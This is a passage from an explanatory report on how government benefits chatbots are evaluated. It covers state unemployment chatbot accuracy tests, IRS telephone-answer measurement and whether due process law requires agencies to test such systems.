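Staff handled every escalation because the test was small. If 5% of chats needed a person and each took 15 minutes, a test with 1,000 users would produce 50 cases and about 12 hours of work. At the same rates, if Propel offered the chat to all 200,000 people who miss a payment each month and 53% used it, staff would have 5,300 cases and more than 1,300 hours of work a month. The arrangement also depends on the model detecting when it can't help, so a confident wrong answer would reach staff only if someone spotted it during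 monitoring.

### Chatbots run by US states

The widest independent test covers unemployment insurance. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, found chatbots on the websites of 25 states and asked each one three questions, first in August 2024 and again in July 2025. Of the 25 chatbots, 14 gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether someone who quits for health reasons can qualify. New York State's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, answered none of the three questions. Most of the chatbots matched questions to prepared answers.

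Five chatbots appeared to use generative AI, meaning that a language model writes the replies. They did much better on those questions, so the researchers asked them 11 harder ones, some of which involved false premises, dates or calculations.

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or unverifiable | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
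| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 39 | 7 | 9 |

The five systems answered 46 of the 55 questions (84% coverage), and seven of those answers (15%) were faulty. The number of faulty answers may be slightly higher, because Ho and colleagues elsewhere describe two wrong answers from Michigan's chatbot rather than the one counted here. They chose questions likely to cause errors, so ordinary users may see fewer errors, and the states may have changed their systems since.

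None of the five chatbots accepted the false premise that anyone unhappy in a job can quit and still claim benefits, although Florida's only thanked the user and asked what else she needed. They did worse on arithmetic and dates. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant needs 1.5 times her earnings in her best quarter, but then concluded that $7,000 was too little for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, when she needed only $4,500. A rules calculator would have caught this error. It would also have caught the error by Mississippi's chatbot, which applied a $780 minimum to a whole year's earnings instead of the best quarter's.

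Many of the 25 chatbots offered a live agent, but usually only when the user asked for one or expressed dissatisfaction. That helps people who get no answer or an obviously bad one, but not a claimant who believes a wrong answer, such as that $7,000 is too little. Texas's chatbot passed the researchers to a person at the first question, which avoids errors but saves the agency little work.

Wisconsin has used a confidence score to route claims rather than questions. During the pandemic, its unemployment agency worked with Google on a model that scored claims held up by an unresolved eligibility issue. The software released the claims it scored as likely to be approved and left the rest to staff. The threshold for release was chosen once, before launch, and the projected error rate varied between 5.5% and 26.8% from week to week over six months. Although an official has claimed that the software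 "made no mistakes", a state audit criticised the agency for relying on its initial tests.

States have continued to add such tools. Some are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and Florida's legislature has budgeted for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Advocates told Axios that they saw little evidence of safeguards. Stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals in 2027 will bring more questions about new rules, and models tend to do worse on such questions. The federal government now also has a chatbot on America.gov, a site the administration wants to make the main portal for federal services (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*).

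### What the services have published

No service has published enough to calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate.

| Service | Questions flagged or declined | Errors that reached users | What happened after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, with no breakdown by cause | 10% of answers inaccurate, with no breakdown by topic or harm | No handover to staff at launch |
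| MyCity | No known figures | Examples from journalists | No known figures |
| Propel's chat test | Staff took every escalation, but no count | No count | Better average outcomes for all users, but no results for escalated cases |
| State unemployment chatbots | Nine of 55 questions unanswered in the researchers' test | Seven faulty answers in the same test | No known figures |

The last column is the weakest. GOV.UK Chat's users may find the answer on the linked page, phone a department or give up, and the published results don't show how many do each. People seeking unemployment benefits often can't reach anyone by phone. In 2021, researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices, and fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a live person. If each call has a 40% chance of success, more than a fifth of people will still not have reached anyone after three calls.

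### How the IRS measures its telephone answers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has measured the accuracy of its telephone advice for decades, as Ho and colleagues describe. It opened a national phone service in 1974, and Congress soon asked its own audit office to check the service. In their first small test, in 1978, the auditors found that staff answered 96% of calls, typically within a minute, and gave correct answers 87% of the time. Specialists, who took the harder questions, were right only 79% of the time. The caseworkers in Los Angeles who received the difficult questions also made more mistakes.

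In 1987 the auditors used different questions and better sampling, and found that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed their methods and set up its own programme of test calls the next year. The auditors checked that programme and found it reliable. The IRS now records calls and has reviewers grade a random sample. Ho and colleagues put the accuracy of its tax-law answers for 2023 at 90.4% in one place and 91.4% in another.

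The IRS also measures how many callers get through, which is the telephone equivalent of coverage. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, but the agency planned for nearly three in ten callers not to reach anyone. At those rates, about 64 of every 100 callers would get a correct answer, compared with about 84 in the 1978 test. The comparison is rough because the questions and methods had changed, but it shows how a service can have a low error rate and still be worse overall.

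GOV.UK Chat's 90% is close to the recent IRS figures, but they were measured on different questions and by different standards, so they don't support the minister's claim that the chatbot does better than people. To test that claim, the UK government would have to put the same questions to the chatbot and its own call centres, and have the same experts grade both sets of answers. Ho and colleagues recommend that benefits agencies use such a human baseline and adjust for the mix of questions, since people may save their hardest questions for a person.

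In 1989 the IRS also tested software that guided phone staff through the questions to ask a taxpayer. Preliminary results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but the auditors pointed out that the agency hadn't checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund more until the IRS had done further tests.

### Whether the law requires such testing

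Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies already have an implied legal duty to evaluate AI systems that affect benefits. The Constitution forbids the government to take away a benefit without due process, meaning a fair procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court listed three factors that determine how much procedure is due: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interests, including cost. An agency that has never measured its system's errors can't estimate the risk of a wrong decision or the value of further safeguards.

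The strongest precedent for requiring agencies to evaluate these systems comes from Michigan, where automated software accused about 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud. A later review found that 93% of the software's fraud findings were wrong, and a state court held that relying on the untested system violated due process under the state constitution. The researchers also cite the rule that agencies must not act arbitrarily, and purchasing rules that call for testing. They concede that none of these is an explicit, binding requirement to evaluate.

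The argument is weaker for chatbots than for systems that decide claims. Michigan took money from people, whereas a chatbot that wrongly tells someone she doesn't qualify takes nothing from her and makes no decision she can appeal. But she has little chance of a remedy afterwards, which is a reason to find the errors first. US courts almost never hold the government to an official's mistaken advice, even when someone relied on it and didn't apply for a benefit. UK tax law is similar. The consumer group Which? explains that HMRC, the tax authority, is bound by its own wrong advice only in narrow circumstances, and that GOV.UK Chat's repeated reminders to check the official page make a claim based on its answers unlikely to succeed.

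A testing duty that applied only to AI could also backfire, because agencies might keep an understaffed phone line whose accuracy nobody has measured to avoid the cost of evaluating a replacement. Ho and colleagues therefore propose requiring less of small pilots, emphasizing monitoring after launch over testing before it, and measuring the human service as well.

Another federal rule may require agencies to send some questions to a person. The US Department of Labor allows only civil servants to advise claimants on their eligibility based on their individual circumstances. Indiana's chatbot told a user that her earnings met two of the state's requirements, which the researchers believe was advice of this kind. An agency that follows the rule strictly would have to send every question like "I earned $7,000, do I qualify?" to a person, even when the chatbot would answer correctly.

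A court can order an agency to measure its service without telling it which technology to use. Applicants for SNAP in Missouri waited on the phone for hours without reaching anyone, and were then denied benefits for missing an interview. The judge ordered the state agency to report its average waiting times and the share of applications it denied because of a missed interview. A similar order for a chatbot could require an agency to report the share of its released answers that were wrong, and how many of the people it sent elsewhere got an answer.
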